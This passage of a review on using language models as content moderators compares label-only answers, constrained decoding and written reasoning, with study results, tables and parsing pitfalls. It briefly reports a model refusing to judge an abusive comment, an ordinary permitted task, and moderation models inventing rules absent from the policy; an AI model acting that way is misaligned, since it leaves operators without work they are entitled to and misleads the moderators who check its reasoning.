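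A model that can interpret an insult but refuses to repeat it may still give the right digit. If an expression was missing from a model's training data, the model needs to get the meaning from another source. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search the web for unfamiliar Chinese slang before it labels the sentence.

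## Label-only answers: what forbidding an explanation costs

Lin and colleagues did not test the Mouse prompt without its ban on explanation. Other researchers have measured the effects of restricting a model's answers. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because they tested different restrictions.

### Three restrictions that look alike

An operator can ask for a binary label without forbidding an explanation. For example, the instruction "end with a 0 or a 1" lets the model write a paragraph first.

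Constrained generation goes further and enforces the format, but that format can include a place for reasoning. For example, a reply in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, can have one field named "reason" and another named "answer".

Forbidding reasoning is a separate step, which the operator can take either by instructing the model to give "no explanation" or by limiting replies to a length too short for any reasoning.

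A moderator that answers with a single digit often combines all three restrictions. Line 5 of the forum prompt requires a digit and forbids any other output, and an operator may also block every token except 0 and 1. If accuracy then falls, the operator can't tell which restriction caused it.

### What a format costs

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave early evidence that requiring a set output format can harm a model's performance. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on reasoning and classification. The three reasoning tasks were school mathematics, joining the last letters of several words, and tracking shuffled objects. The four classification tasks were choosing among 49 diagnoses, sorting financial texts, judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, and identifying stereotypes. The models answered in ordinary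 prose, in prose that a second step converted to a format, in a format that the prompt requested, or in JSON mode, which forces valid JSON.

On the reasoning tasks, stricter formats usually meant lower accuracy. On the classification tasks, JSON mode performed about as well as the other formats and sometimes did best. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by narrowing the possible answers. That explanation is uncertain, because JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not a label from the list.

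Part of the drop in reasoning performance came from answering before reasoning, rather than from the format itself. In the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason, so the reason came too late to help.

The stereotype task is the closest of the seven tasks to moderation, but it is weak evidence on its own. Tam and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research had found that changing the prompt's format could change scores on it by up to 56%.

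*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. The study gave ten models writing tasks and problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. It then ran the same format-requesting prompts with and without constrained generation, which enforces the format. Across the six models whose weights are public, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while constrained generation accounted for 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free answers.

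Of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed almost no loss from the request and gained between one and three points on average, while the older GPT-5 nano lost about five. Enforcement still caused one large drop. Accuracy fell by 59 points when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write its mathematics answers in XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on that format.

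All the formats in these tests kept a field for reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of formatting an answer, not the effect of allowing only a label. The results do suggest that length matters. Correct answers most often turned into wrong ones when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer than it was without a required format, and more than 40% of them changed at the extremes.

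Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely, then making a second call to put the answer into the required format. This was significantly more accurate than writing the formatted answer in a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons, and significantly less accurate in two. A moderator could do the same and still output a digit, but the extra call would give up the savings that make a single-digit answer attractive.

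### When constrained generation can help

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm if the comparison is fair. ("Constrained decoding" is another name for constrained generation.) They point out that earlier tests often compared a constrained answer to one prompt with a free answer to a different prompt. Their proof holds the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning fixed. For a one-token answer, it reduces to

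P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, free) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens before the software blocked the rest. Z can't exceed 1, so the probability of a correct answer can't fall.

Suppose a model reading a harmless post assigns a probability of 0.5 to the digit 0 (harmless), 0.3 to the digit 1 (toxic), and 0.2 to everything else, such as the opening word of a sentence. Z, the total probability of the two digits, is then 0.8. Blocking everything else raises the probability of the correct digit from 0.5 to 0.625 and that of the wrong digit from 0.3 to 0.375. Accuracy improves because some replies that would have counted as errors become correct labels. Others become false alarms, which matters if the operator would have sent an unreadable reply to a human.

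The proof also counts any reply outside the required format as wrong. But a model that starts with a sentence might reason its way to the right answer, and a more lenient parser might find the verdict in that sentence. In either case, the reply would have some value that the formula leaves out.

In experiments on mathematics and letter puzzles with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained answers matched or beat free ones under equal conditions. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 60.7% to 66.1% when a second model extracted its answers under constraint. The most consistent gains came from rules about which answers could be valid, such as requiring exactly four letters, rather than rules about punctuation or layout. Restricting a moderator to 0 and 1 is also a rule about valid answers. But the models solving the puzzles could reason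 freely before the constrained answer, and a moderator limited to one digit cannot.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, studied a situation closer to the moderator's. They tested eleven open models on classifying banking questions (Banking77), requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150), factual claims (FEVER), sentiment (SST-5) and discussion topics (20 Newsgroups). The models wrote no reasoning whether or not their output was constrained, so the comparison isolates the effect of the constraint. The table gives the net change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the software forced a plain-text label.

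| Model | Banking77 | CLINC150 | FEVER | SST-5 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −9.9 | −3.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | +0.1 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The change was below 0.2 points on every set for all eight larger models, which have about 4 billion parameters or more. These models already gave a bare label when the prompt asked for one, so the software had almost nothing to block. Without the constraint, the smallest model often began with something else, perhaps a bullet point or the word "Answer". Cook and Song searched these free replies for a label, so a correct one still counted. Constrained generation forced the model to start with a label, even if every permitted token had a low probability. The model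 could therefore lose ten points on Banking77 without contradicting the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, who would have counted the stray opening as a failure.

A small net change in accuracy can hide many changed labels. When Cook and Song compared Qwen3 14B's free answers with its forced JSON answers on the sentiment set, the constraint corrected 7.5% of the items and made 8.9% wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, although about one item in six had switched between right and wrong. Palla and colleagues saw a similar effect when they edited the punctuation of a policy.

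Replacing each label with a single-token code had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy by three to six points even without constrained generation. The digits 0 and 1 are codes of this kind, since 1 means "toxic" only because the prompt defines it that way. The drop was under one point for Gemma 4 31B, and it may be smaller with two labels than with the 151 in CLINC150. An operator could check for a drop by running the same posts with "toxic" and "non-toxic" as the answers, or with the digits swapped.

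### Forcing yes or no on sarcastic comments

Gole, Nwadiugwu and Miranskyy (2023), in *On Sarcasm Detection with OpenAI GPT-based Models*, tested forced answers on sarcasm detection, a judgement moderators often have to make. Their test set contained 3,406 replies from Reddit's politics forum, half of them sarcastic, along with the preceding comments. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", but the models often answered in full sentences, and some returned nothing or produced garbled text. A program searched each answer for either word. In a second run, the researchers used logit bias, a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens, to restrict the models to "yes" or "no".

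Forcing the models to return a label eliminated the unusable answers but did not make the oldest models any better at the task. The labels from the two smallest GPT-3 models contained no information about whether a comment was sarcastic. The smallest, ada, had given no usable answer for 99.85% of the comments. With forced labels, it had an accuracy of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.666, the same as a program that calls every comment sarcastic. The next size up, babbage, also had an accuracy of 0.500, but its F1 was zero because it correctly identified none of the sarcastic comments.

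Forcing a label-only answer also lowered the accuracy of two GPT-4 versions, even though they had already answered almost every time. The June 2023 version fell from 0.701 to 0.680 and the November version from 0.717 to 0.694, while the March version stayed at about 0.60. Having to attempt hard cases they had previously left unanswered can't explain these drops. Gole and colleagues left missing answers out of their accuracy figures, but the June version had none and the November version had about one.

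The published scores show that false alarms increased. Half the comments are sarcastic, so accuracy and F1 together give the recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of sincere comments labelled sarcastic), as they did for Mouse. The November version's recall rose from about 80% to 89%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 37% to 50%. The June version's recall hardly changed, while its false-alarm rate rose from 49% to 54%. Forcing an answer made both versions output "yes" more often. The November version may have mainly shifted its threshold and lost little of its ability to tell sarcastic comments from sincere ones.

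The reason for this is not obvious. Adding the same amount to the scores of "yes" and "no" leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it should not favour either one. The unforced models may have benefited from writing a few words before their verdict. Or the setting may have covered only some spellings, since "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens. The experiment does not separate these explanations, so it can't show that forbidding reasoning caused the loss.

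A model trained for the task performed well even when limited to a short answer. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), Gole and Miranskyy trained Llama-2-13B on labelled comments from the same forum. The model could output only 1 or 0, yet its accuracy reached 0.835, about the same as the average human's 0.83. Training can apparently teach a model to make the necessary judgements without working out each case in writing.

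### Removing one sentence

There is a theoretical reason to expect a ban on reasoning to hurt performance somewhat. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that models limited to a finite set of answers, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in a class called TC0, roughly those solvable in a fixed number of parallel steps. Written reasoning lets a model use the result of one step in the next. The proof does not show how many toxicity verdicts need those extra steps. Judging an open insult probably doesn't, but judging a sentence with several layers of disguise might.

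The largest measured effect of such a ban comes from medical images. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had MedGemma, a medical model from Google, sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. With one prompt, the model had to give the three most likely types and their probabilities. With the other, it had to give a probability for each of the nine, and the prompt ended with a ban that began "Do not add commentary, reasoning, a chosen answer". On the main set of about 10,000 images, accuracy was 38% with the first prompt and 22% with the second. Guessing would score 11%.

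The prompts differed in two ways, so Sinhal and colleagues wrote a third that asked for all nine probabilities without the ban on explanation. On samples of 1,800 images from each of two sets, removing the ban raised accuracy from about 18% to 38% in the first and from 20% to 40% in the second. Among images for which both prompts gave a usable reply, the gains were 18.8 and 19.1 points. With the ban, the model chose the same tissue type in 81% of its answers on the first sample and never chose two of the nine types.

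Sinhal and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens with both prompts. MedGemma wrote about 480 tokens on average without the prohibitions and 86 with them, so it had not run out of space. The team can't say which of the three prohibitions made the results worse, because they removed all three together. They suspect the ban on reasoning, since the model wrote so much more once the prohibitions were gone.

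Their own first prompt gives some reason for doubt. Its replies averaged only 37 tokens, barely enough for three names and three numbers, yet it was as accurate as the prompt that produced long reasoning, so the task evidently didn't require written reasoning. The ban on choosing an answer may have mattered more, and a moderation prompt requires the model to choose.

The result may also not carry over to moderation because the task used images and asked for nine probabilities that added up to one, not a single label. It may also be specific to MedGemma. Three other models lost only two to five points between the three-type prompt and the nine-type prompt with the ban, compared with about 21 for MedGemma on the same images. One of them, Mistral Small 3.1, was about as accurate as MedGemma with the three-type prompt. Operators should test the effect of banning explanations on each model rather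 than assume a loss of 19 points or no loss.

### When the reply is not a label

A program has to parse the model's reply into a verdict, which is trivial when the reply is a single digit and surprisingly error-prone otherwise. Asking for only the label may not prevent a longer reply. In the pathology study, the prompt without the ban on explanations still told MedGemma to respond in exactly the given format "and nothing else", but the model wrote several hundred tokens of analysis.

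Extra text can cause a parser to record the wrong label. One parsing rule in that study went through an ordered list of tissue types and recorded the first one that appeared anywhere in the reply. If the model gave its label as "background" but mentioned "debris" in passing, the rule could record "debris". A stricter rule read only the line marked as the label, and the two rules gave different labels for about 2% of images in the full sets. This changed one conclusion, since one method beat another on the second set only under the loose rule.

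Similar mistakes are easy to make in moderation. A program that searches for the word "toxic" will find it in "non-toxic". A program that takes the first digit will read "I see 0 threats here, but it is an insult, so 1" as a 0. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asks models to rate comments with a letter from A, very toxic, to D, not toxic, and reads the first letter of the reply. This works when the model follows the instruction, but a program that applied the rule literally to a reply beginning "Difficult to say" would record "not toxic".

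The share of unreadable replies also depends on the pairing of model and format. In the stereotype task that Tam and colleagues used, about 10% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies were unreadable, compared with 0.4% of its XML replies. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 1.6% in JSON and 22% in XML. Asking a second model to repair the broken replies improved the scores. An operator who switches models may need to check the parser again, even if the policy and the posts stay the same.

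Replies can also be empty. Sinhal and colleagues excluded a model with a separate reasoning stage because it returned only empty replies. They had capped replies at 256 tokens, and the model needed between 1,073 and 1,765 to reason and answer. An operator who caps replies at a few tokens to save money could get the same result from any model whose hidden reasoning counts towards the limit.

Refusals are a particular risk with abusive text. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked whether a comment saying that women deserve harassment was toxic. The model replied that it could not generate toxic text, as if asked to write the comment rather than judge it. A parser looking for a digit would find none in that reply, while one looking for the word "toxic" would correctly flag the comment, but only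 because the refusal happens to contain that word.

The program needs a default for replies it can't read, whatever the cause. Suppose a test set has 100 toxic posts. The model refuses to judge 20 of them, labels 64 of the other 80 as toxic and misses 16.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 64 / 80 = 80% |
| Record them as 0 | 64 / 100 = 64% |
| Record them as 1 | 84 / 100 = 84% |

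The model's behaviour is the same in each row. A default of 0 would let through posts the model refused to discuss, which may be among the worst. A default of 1 would catch them but also flag harmless posts that provoke a refusal, such as a victim's description of abuse. Leaving refusals out, as Gole and colleagues did with missing answers, makes a model look better than it would be in use. Cook and Song counted unreadable replies as errors, which is stricter but doesn't show whether the errors would be misses or false alarms.

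Unreadable replies also tend to cluster. When explanations were forbidden, MedGemma gave all nine tissue types a probability of zero for about 7% of the images in the main set. These failures were concentrated in images with little texture, and occurred in 46% of the images of fat. A low overall failure rate on a forum could hide a high one for a particular dialect or subject, so it makes sense to count failures by type of post before choosing a default label. Sending the affected posts to a human is safer than defaulting to either label, if there are few enough to review.

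Constrained generation removes the parsing problem, but it also removes the warning that an unparseable answer gave the operator. A model that would have refused or written nonsense now returns a 0 or a 1 that looks like any other label. An operator with access to token probabilities can keep the warning by recording Z, the combined probability of the two digits before the software blocked everything else. A very low Z means the model was about to write something else, and the operator could send that post to a human even though the model returned a digit.

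### Evidence from toxicity prompts

None of the format experiments above measured toxicity verdicts. The closest task was sarcasm, and the models in that study are now old. Toxicity researchers use prompts that would allow a direct comparison. *SMARTER* (2025), a method for training models to detect and explain toxic posts, has one prompt template for a bare label and another for use with explanations. In a third template, a model judges whether an explanation supports or contradicts its label, which is useful because the two can disagree.

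An explanation can mislead even when it matches the verdict. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators reviewed the explanations that a hate speech detector gave for its flags. Their comments indicated that the explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was, consistent with the system's tendency to flag too much. A persuasive explanation of this kind may lead a moderator to uphold a mistaken flag, whereas a label alone would leave them to judge the post for themselves.

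Asking for a short answer may also cause a model with a separate reasoning stage to skip that stage. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5, with reasoning set to medium, was asked whether a comment was toxic and told to "Simply answer 'Yes' or 'No'". The response contained no reasoning content. One example can't show how often this happens, but an operator who pays for a reasoning mode should check that the model is using it.

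An operator can measure the effect of requiring a bare label by running the model three times on the same labelled posts. In the first run, the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a digit. In the second, the prompt instructs it to give only the digit, and in the third, software also blocks any other output. The difference between the first two runs shows the effect of removing written reasoning, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of enforcement. The GPT-4 results suggest that a restriction can change how often a model answers "yes", so the operator should compare misses and false alarms separately rather than rely on accuracy alone.

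## Reasoning before the verdict: better accuracy, weaker at strict thresholds

Reasoning before the verdict should help most with implied insults. An invented comment from the game forum reads, "Great aim. Did your carer hold the mouse for you?" It contains no slur, threat or swear word. To see the insult, a reader has to notice that the praise is sarcastic and that "carer" implies a disability. Reasoning first lets a model write out both inferences and use them in its verdict, instead of going straight from the comment to the digit.

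Reasoning before the verdict may not always improve accuracy. Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that the reasoning adds no information, because the model derives all of it from the prompt and the post. It can only make the answer easier to compute, and a mistake in an early step can carry over into the verdict.

### One model, two modes

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared the same models with and without written reasoning on two tasks. The first was safety detection, labelling text "Safe" or "Unsafe". The nine test sets contained requests to chatbots and chatbots' replies, so the results may not carry over exactly to forum posts. The second was hallucination detection, checking whether a given document supported an answer.

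The team tested eight models without further training. Five were ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1) had a built-in reasoning stage. The team also trained Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples that included written reasoning, and tested two Lynx models already trained to detect hallucinations.

The model wrote its reasoning before the label in the reasoning mode and gave only the label in the direct mode. To stop the three reasoning models from reasoning in the direct mode, the team inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply. In both modes, the team supplied the opening of the answer, up to the label, and read the token probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that point. This gave every item a score between 0 and 1, so the team could move the threshold.

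At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning raised the trained Llama model's accuracy on safety from 76.9% to 80.6%. The largest gain among the trained models was 11.1 points, for Lynx-8B on hallucinations. Without further training, reasoning made little difference to safety accuracy for most of the eight models. Five gained between 0.2 and 2.5 points and two lost about 2, while the smallest model gained 11.

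### When false alarms must be rare

With reasoning, the trained Llama model caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. On a forum with a million comments, 1% of them toxic, those rates would produce about 151,000 false alarms and 7,700 correct flags.

The table shows the trained model's recall when a higher threshold holds the false-alarm rate to a given limit.

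| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Recall, direct | Recall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the forum would have about 9,900 false alarms in either mode, but the direct mode would catch 4,000 toxic comments and the reasoning mode 1,380. All eight models without further training also had lower average recall at this rate when they reasoned, by 2 to 24 points.

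Results on single test sets were sometimes extreme. On XSTest, which was built to expose exaggerated caution, the trained model with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe replies at the default threshold but none at the 1% limit, where the direct mode still caught 78.2%. The figures at the 1% limit depend on very few items, since 1% of the safe replies in XSTest is three or four.

### How confidence climbs

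To find out why recall collapsed, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token, made the model answer, and recorded the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning, so the model flagged the request.

The team then averaged these curves over many false alarms and found the same rise in several models. Some rise was inevitable, because the team had selected harmless items that ended above 0.5. But the selection doesn't explain why so many ended close to 1, where even a strict threshold doesn't exclude them. Reasoning can also correct false alarms. In one comparison with Llama-3-8B, the direct mode produced 1,095 false alarms. Reasoning corrected 705 of them and added 63, leaving 453. The remaining false alarms tended to have very high scores.

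When the trained model reasoned first, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The direct mode gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including for many of the posts it got wrong. Ten invented posts show how this difference can raise accuracy but lower recall at a strict threshold.

| Mode | Scores of five toxic posts | Scores of five harmless posts | Correct at 0.5 | Toxic posts caught with no false alarms |
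|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Reasoning | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the direct mode raises two false alarms and misses two toxic posts, while the reasoning mode makes one of each error. If the operator allows no false alarms, raising the direct mode's threshold to 0.62 removes both and keeps all three correct flags. In the reasoning mode, the one false alarm scores 0.98, higher than three of the four toxic posts the model caught, so a threshold high enough to remove it also loses those three posts.

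### How much of the accuracy gain is real

From the published scores, part of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the default threshold of 0.5. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. For the trained Llama model on safety, it was 0.884 in the direct mode and 0.855 with reasoning. The direct mode therefore ranked the items better, even though it was less accurate at the default threshold.

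On OpenAI's moderation test set, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%. The rates that Chegini and colleagues report imply that about 31% of the items were unsafe. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the direct mode caught 74.9% of these, giving an accuracy of about 89%. Moving the direct mode's threshold would therefore have improved accuracy more than reasoning did. This doesn't hold for every test set. On WildGuardTest's user requests, for example, reasoning is still slightly ahead of the direct mode at a 5% false-alarm rate.

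Reasoning can also do better at a strict limit if it raises few false alarms to begin with. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers after reasoning. At the 1% limit, it caught 70.6% of the bad ones, compared with 26.6% in the direct mode.

One of the two remedies tested was to average the scores from the two modes. This raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%, better than either mode alone. On safety, averaging was more of a compromise. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall at the 1% limit was 33.0%, between 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without, while accuracy was slightly higher than in either mode. Averaging also requires generating the reasoning for every post.

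The other remedy was to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was, for example, 90% certain. On one test set, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit, though the direct mode remained better overall.

Token probabilities worked better than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. In the direct mode, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit averaged 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. With reasoning, the figures were 16.8% and 15.5%. A model that outputs only a few different numbers gives many posts the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

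### Removing the reasoning from training

The trained Llama model had learned from examples that included reasoning, even though the direct mode skipped it. Na trained separate models on the same 127,465 examples, with and without the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na also trained an older kind of classifier, with about a third as many parameters, on labels alone. It scored 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the computation, and its recall at a strict false-alarm rate was far higher than the reasoning model's.

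Na suspects that the model often settles on its verdict before it writes the reasoning. When he had it write the reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. That alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect, because different chains of reasoning could all lead the model to the same answer. He also examined the numbers inside the model early, midway and late in the reasoning, and the early ones already pointed to the final verdict. This may be typical of easy items, but the climb from 9% to 99% shows that reasoning can reverse the model's initial leaning.

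Commercial models may not gain much accuracy from reasoning either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every Gemini, Claude and GPT model tested had a higher F1 with reasoning off, although the experiment allowed only brief reasoning.

Na cautions that the usual safety tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. Implied insults are a better test of what reasoning can do.

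### Learning from explained labels

In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) tested reasoning on implied hate. They collected 52,137 posts from eight datasets and had GPT-3.5 explain each post's human label. They gave GPT-3.5 the label, its definition and the annotators' notes on the target or the reason, so it was justifying a known answer.

Before they were trained on this collection, Llama 2 models did better on two general hate speech tests when they had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. They did worse on two tests of implied hate, where reasoning should have helped. Telling the models to reason evidently didn't give them the knowledge they needed to understand what was implied.

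Training changed this. Nghiem and Daumé trained models on the collection, then on up to 256 examples with explanations per category from each test's own data. They compared the best of these models with one trained on all of that test's data without explanations or definitions. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test | Explained examples | All data, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (hateful or not) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
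| HateXplain (hate, offensive or normal) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Latent Hate (explicit, implicit or no hate) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Implicit Hate (six kinds) | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The models trained on explained examples did better on the two tests of implied hate, with 768 examples against 11,460 on the first and 1,536 against 2,707 on the second. The explanations may not account for all of the difference, because those models had also been trained on the 52,137 posts in the collection. Training on the same posts with the explanations removed would show how much the explanations helped.

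Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ToxiFrench*, used reasoning steps much like those in the game forum's prompt. Their 53,622 comments come from the forums of a French video-game site. GPT-4o-mini restated each comment in plain terms, assessed its tone and intent, named any implied form of toxicity, gave a score from 0 to 10 and ended with a 0 or a 1. The team kept the reasoning but had a person label the roughly 10% of comments where the final digit was in doubt.

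They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to write these steps before its verdict. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 77.2% to about 62%, and the model caught only 27% of toxic comments. Because 4% of the training comments were toxic, it had learned to answer 0 (not toxic) too often. Showing it toxic comments more often during training raised accuracy to 82.3%.

Delaval and colleagues next improved accuracy by giving the reasoning less weight during training. Ordinary training counts every token equally, so a one-digit label has little influence beside a long explanation. After each pass through the data, they multiplied the label's weight by a factor such as five and divided the reasoning's weight by the same factor. With a factor of five, the label counts 25 times as much as a reasoning token after one pass and 625 times as much after two. Accuracy rose to 85.7%, and further training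 on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 86.5%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-4o.

The final model caught 85% of toxic comments, up from 66% before training, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 11% to 12%. GPT-4o caught 99% but wrongly flagged 30% of harmless comments. The team argues that the new weighting ties the verdict more closely to the reasoning. The accuracy scores aren't enough to confirm this, since a model could also improve by learning to output the right digit whatever reasoning it had written. The team didn't train the same model on labels alone, and it doesn't report recall at strict thresholds. The data come from one forum and reflect the judgement of very few annotators.

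### Reasoning about a written policy

The safety prompts in *Reasoning's Razor* asked whether a text was "safe or unsafe" without defining either word or including a policy, so the model had no rule to reason from. Moderation models such as gpt-oss-safeguard receive the operator's policy and reason about how it applies. OpenAI argues that this helps them follow rules they weren't trained on, and recommends them for new kinds of harm, subtle cases and policies with too few examples to train a classifier.

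OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 for the larger model of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of requests to a chatbot. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 80.4% and 76.7%. Both models reason, so the gain reflects the extra training in applying policies and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI doesn't give recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it is unknown whether a written policy prevents the overconfident false alarms that Chegini and colleagues found.

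Developers can read the model's reasoning to look for where it misapplied a rule. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, so a moderator handling an appeal would need to check it against the policy.

### Simple labels and fine distinctions

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) looked at how the effect of reasoning varies with the number of possible labels. They tested seven families of models on film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five and social media comments with 27 emotions. On average, the reasoning versions scored 4.8 points lower in F1 with two labels and 3.6 lower with five, but 2.0 higher with 27.

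The largest loss, 19.9 points on film reviews, came from comparing two different models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and it disappeared when both received examples. Switching reasoning on and off within the same model is a cleaner test, and in those comparisons reasoning helped with film reviews in 9 of 14 cases and with emotions in 12 of 14. It raised one model's emotion score from 22% to 38%. The evidence that reasoning helps with fine distinctions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms simple ones.

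When reasoning made results worse, Huang and Wang often found that the model gave too much weight to details. In a clearly positive film review, it might focus on a complaint about a subplot and occasionally change its verdict to negative. An LLM moderator could make the same mistake with a friendly comment that contains one rough word.

The number of labels is a poor measure of how hard a decision is, and a choice between two toxicity labels can be easy or hard. An open threat is easy to label, like a clearly negative review. The comment about the carer is harder and closer to the emotion task, because the model has to distinguish teasing from contempt before it can choose a digit.

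### Prompts that list steps but allow only a digit

The forum prompt and the Mouse prompt both list steps and then forbid the model to write them out. Unless the model has a separate reasoning stage, it is working in the direct mode and doesn't get the benefits of written reasoning. An operator who sees only the digit and can't raise the threshold also can't use the direct mode's advantage at strict thresholds.

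The extra wording may still help, particularly if it explains what counts as a violation. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two chatbot replies. Reasoning improved most results, but a written checklist worked better on safety questions. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.2% with a plain prompt, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with the checklist and no reasoning. The smallest model did slightly worse with the checklist, so a model needs some ability to use one. The checklists set out criteria, such as what a proper refusal contains, so they resemble the forum prompt's definition of toxicity more than its instruction to put slang into plain language.

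Developers can also train models to reason without writing the steps out. The guard models in *RealGuard* (2026) carry out intermediate steps as internal numerical states, and reach a decision 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than a guard model that writes its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar model that can produce a written version of its reasoning on request. In six of nine tests, this model identified the unsafe words in a prompt better than the model it had learned from. Both systems needed special training, so they don't show that an ordinary model will carry out hidden steps when prompted to.

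An operator who can see token probabilities could score every post in the direct mode and use the reasoning mode only for posts with middling scores, which keeps the cost down. Kath and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which slower models handle unclear cases such as sarcasm. A score of 0.99 after reasoning shouldn't trigger automatic removal, since a false alarm can score just as high.

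## Safety-Flag: how far a moderator's confidence can be trusted

Sending a model's low-confidence verdicts to a person or a slower model helps only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Hu (2026) tested this in *Safety-Flag* for ten moderators on one collection of texts. Six were general-purpose open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, none of them recent, and four were guard models. Two GPT models and a version of Llama trained to reason served as reference points.

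### Seven datasets and one question

Hu took about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven existing datasets and converted every label to "flag" or "do not flag".

| Dataset | Text to judge | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A request to a chatbot and the reply | Any of 14 kinds of harm |
| XSTest | A request to a chatbot | A request that is unsafe, rather than one that only sounds unsafe |
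| Ethics | A description of an action | An immoral action |
| WildGuard | A request, sometimes written to get past safeguards | A harmful request |
| Aegis | A request or an exchange with a chatbot | A breach of a detailed list of rules |
| ToxiChat | A query or dialogue, from Reddit-derived data | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a group of people | A human toxicity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |

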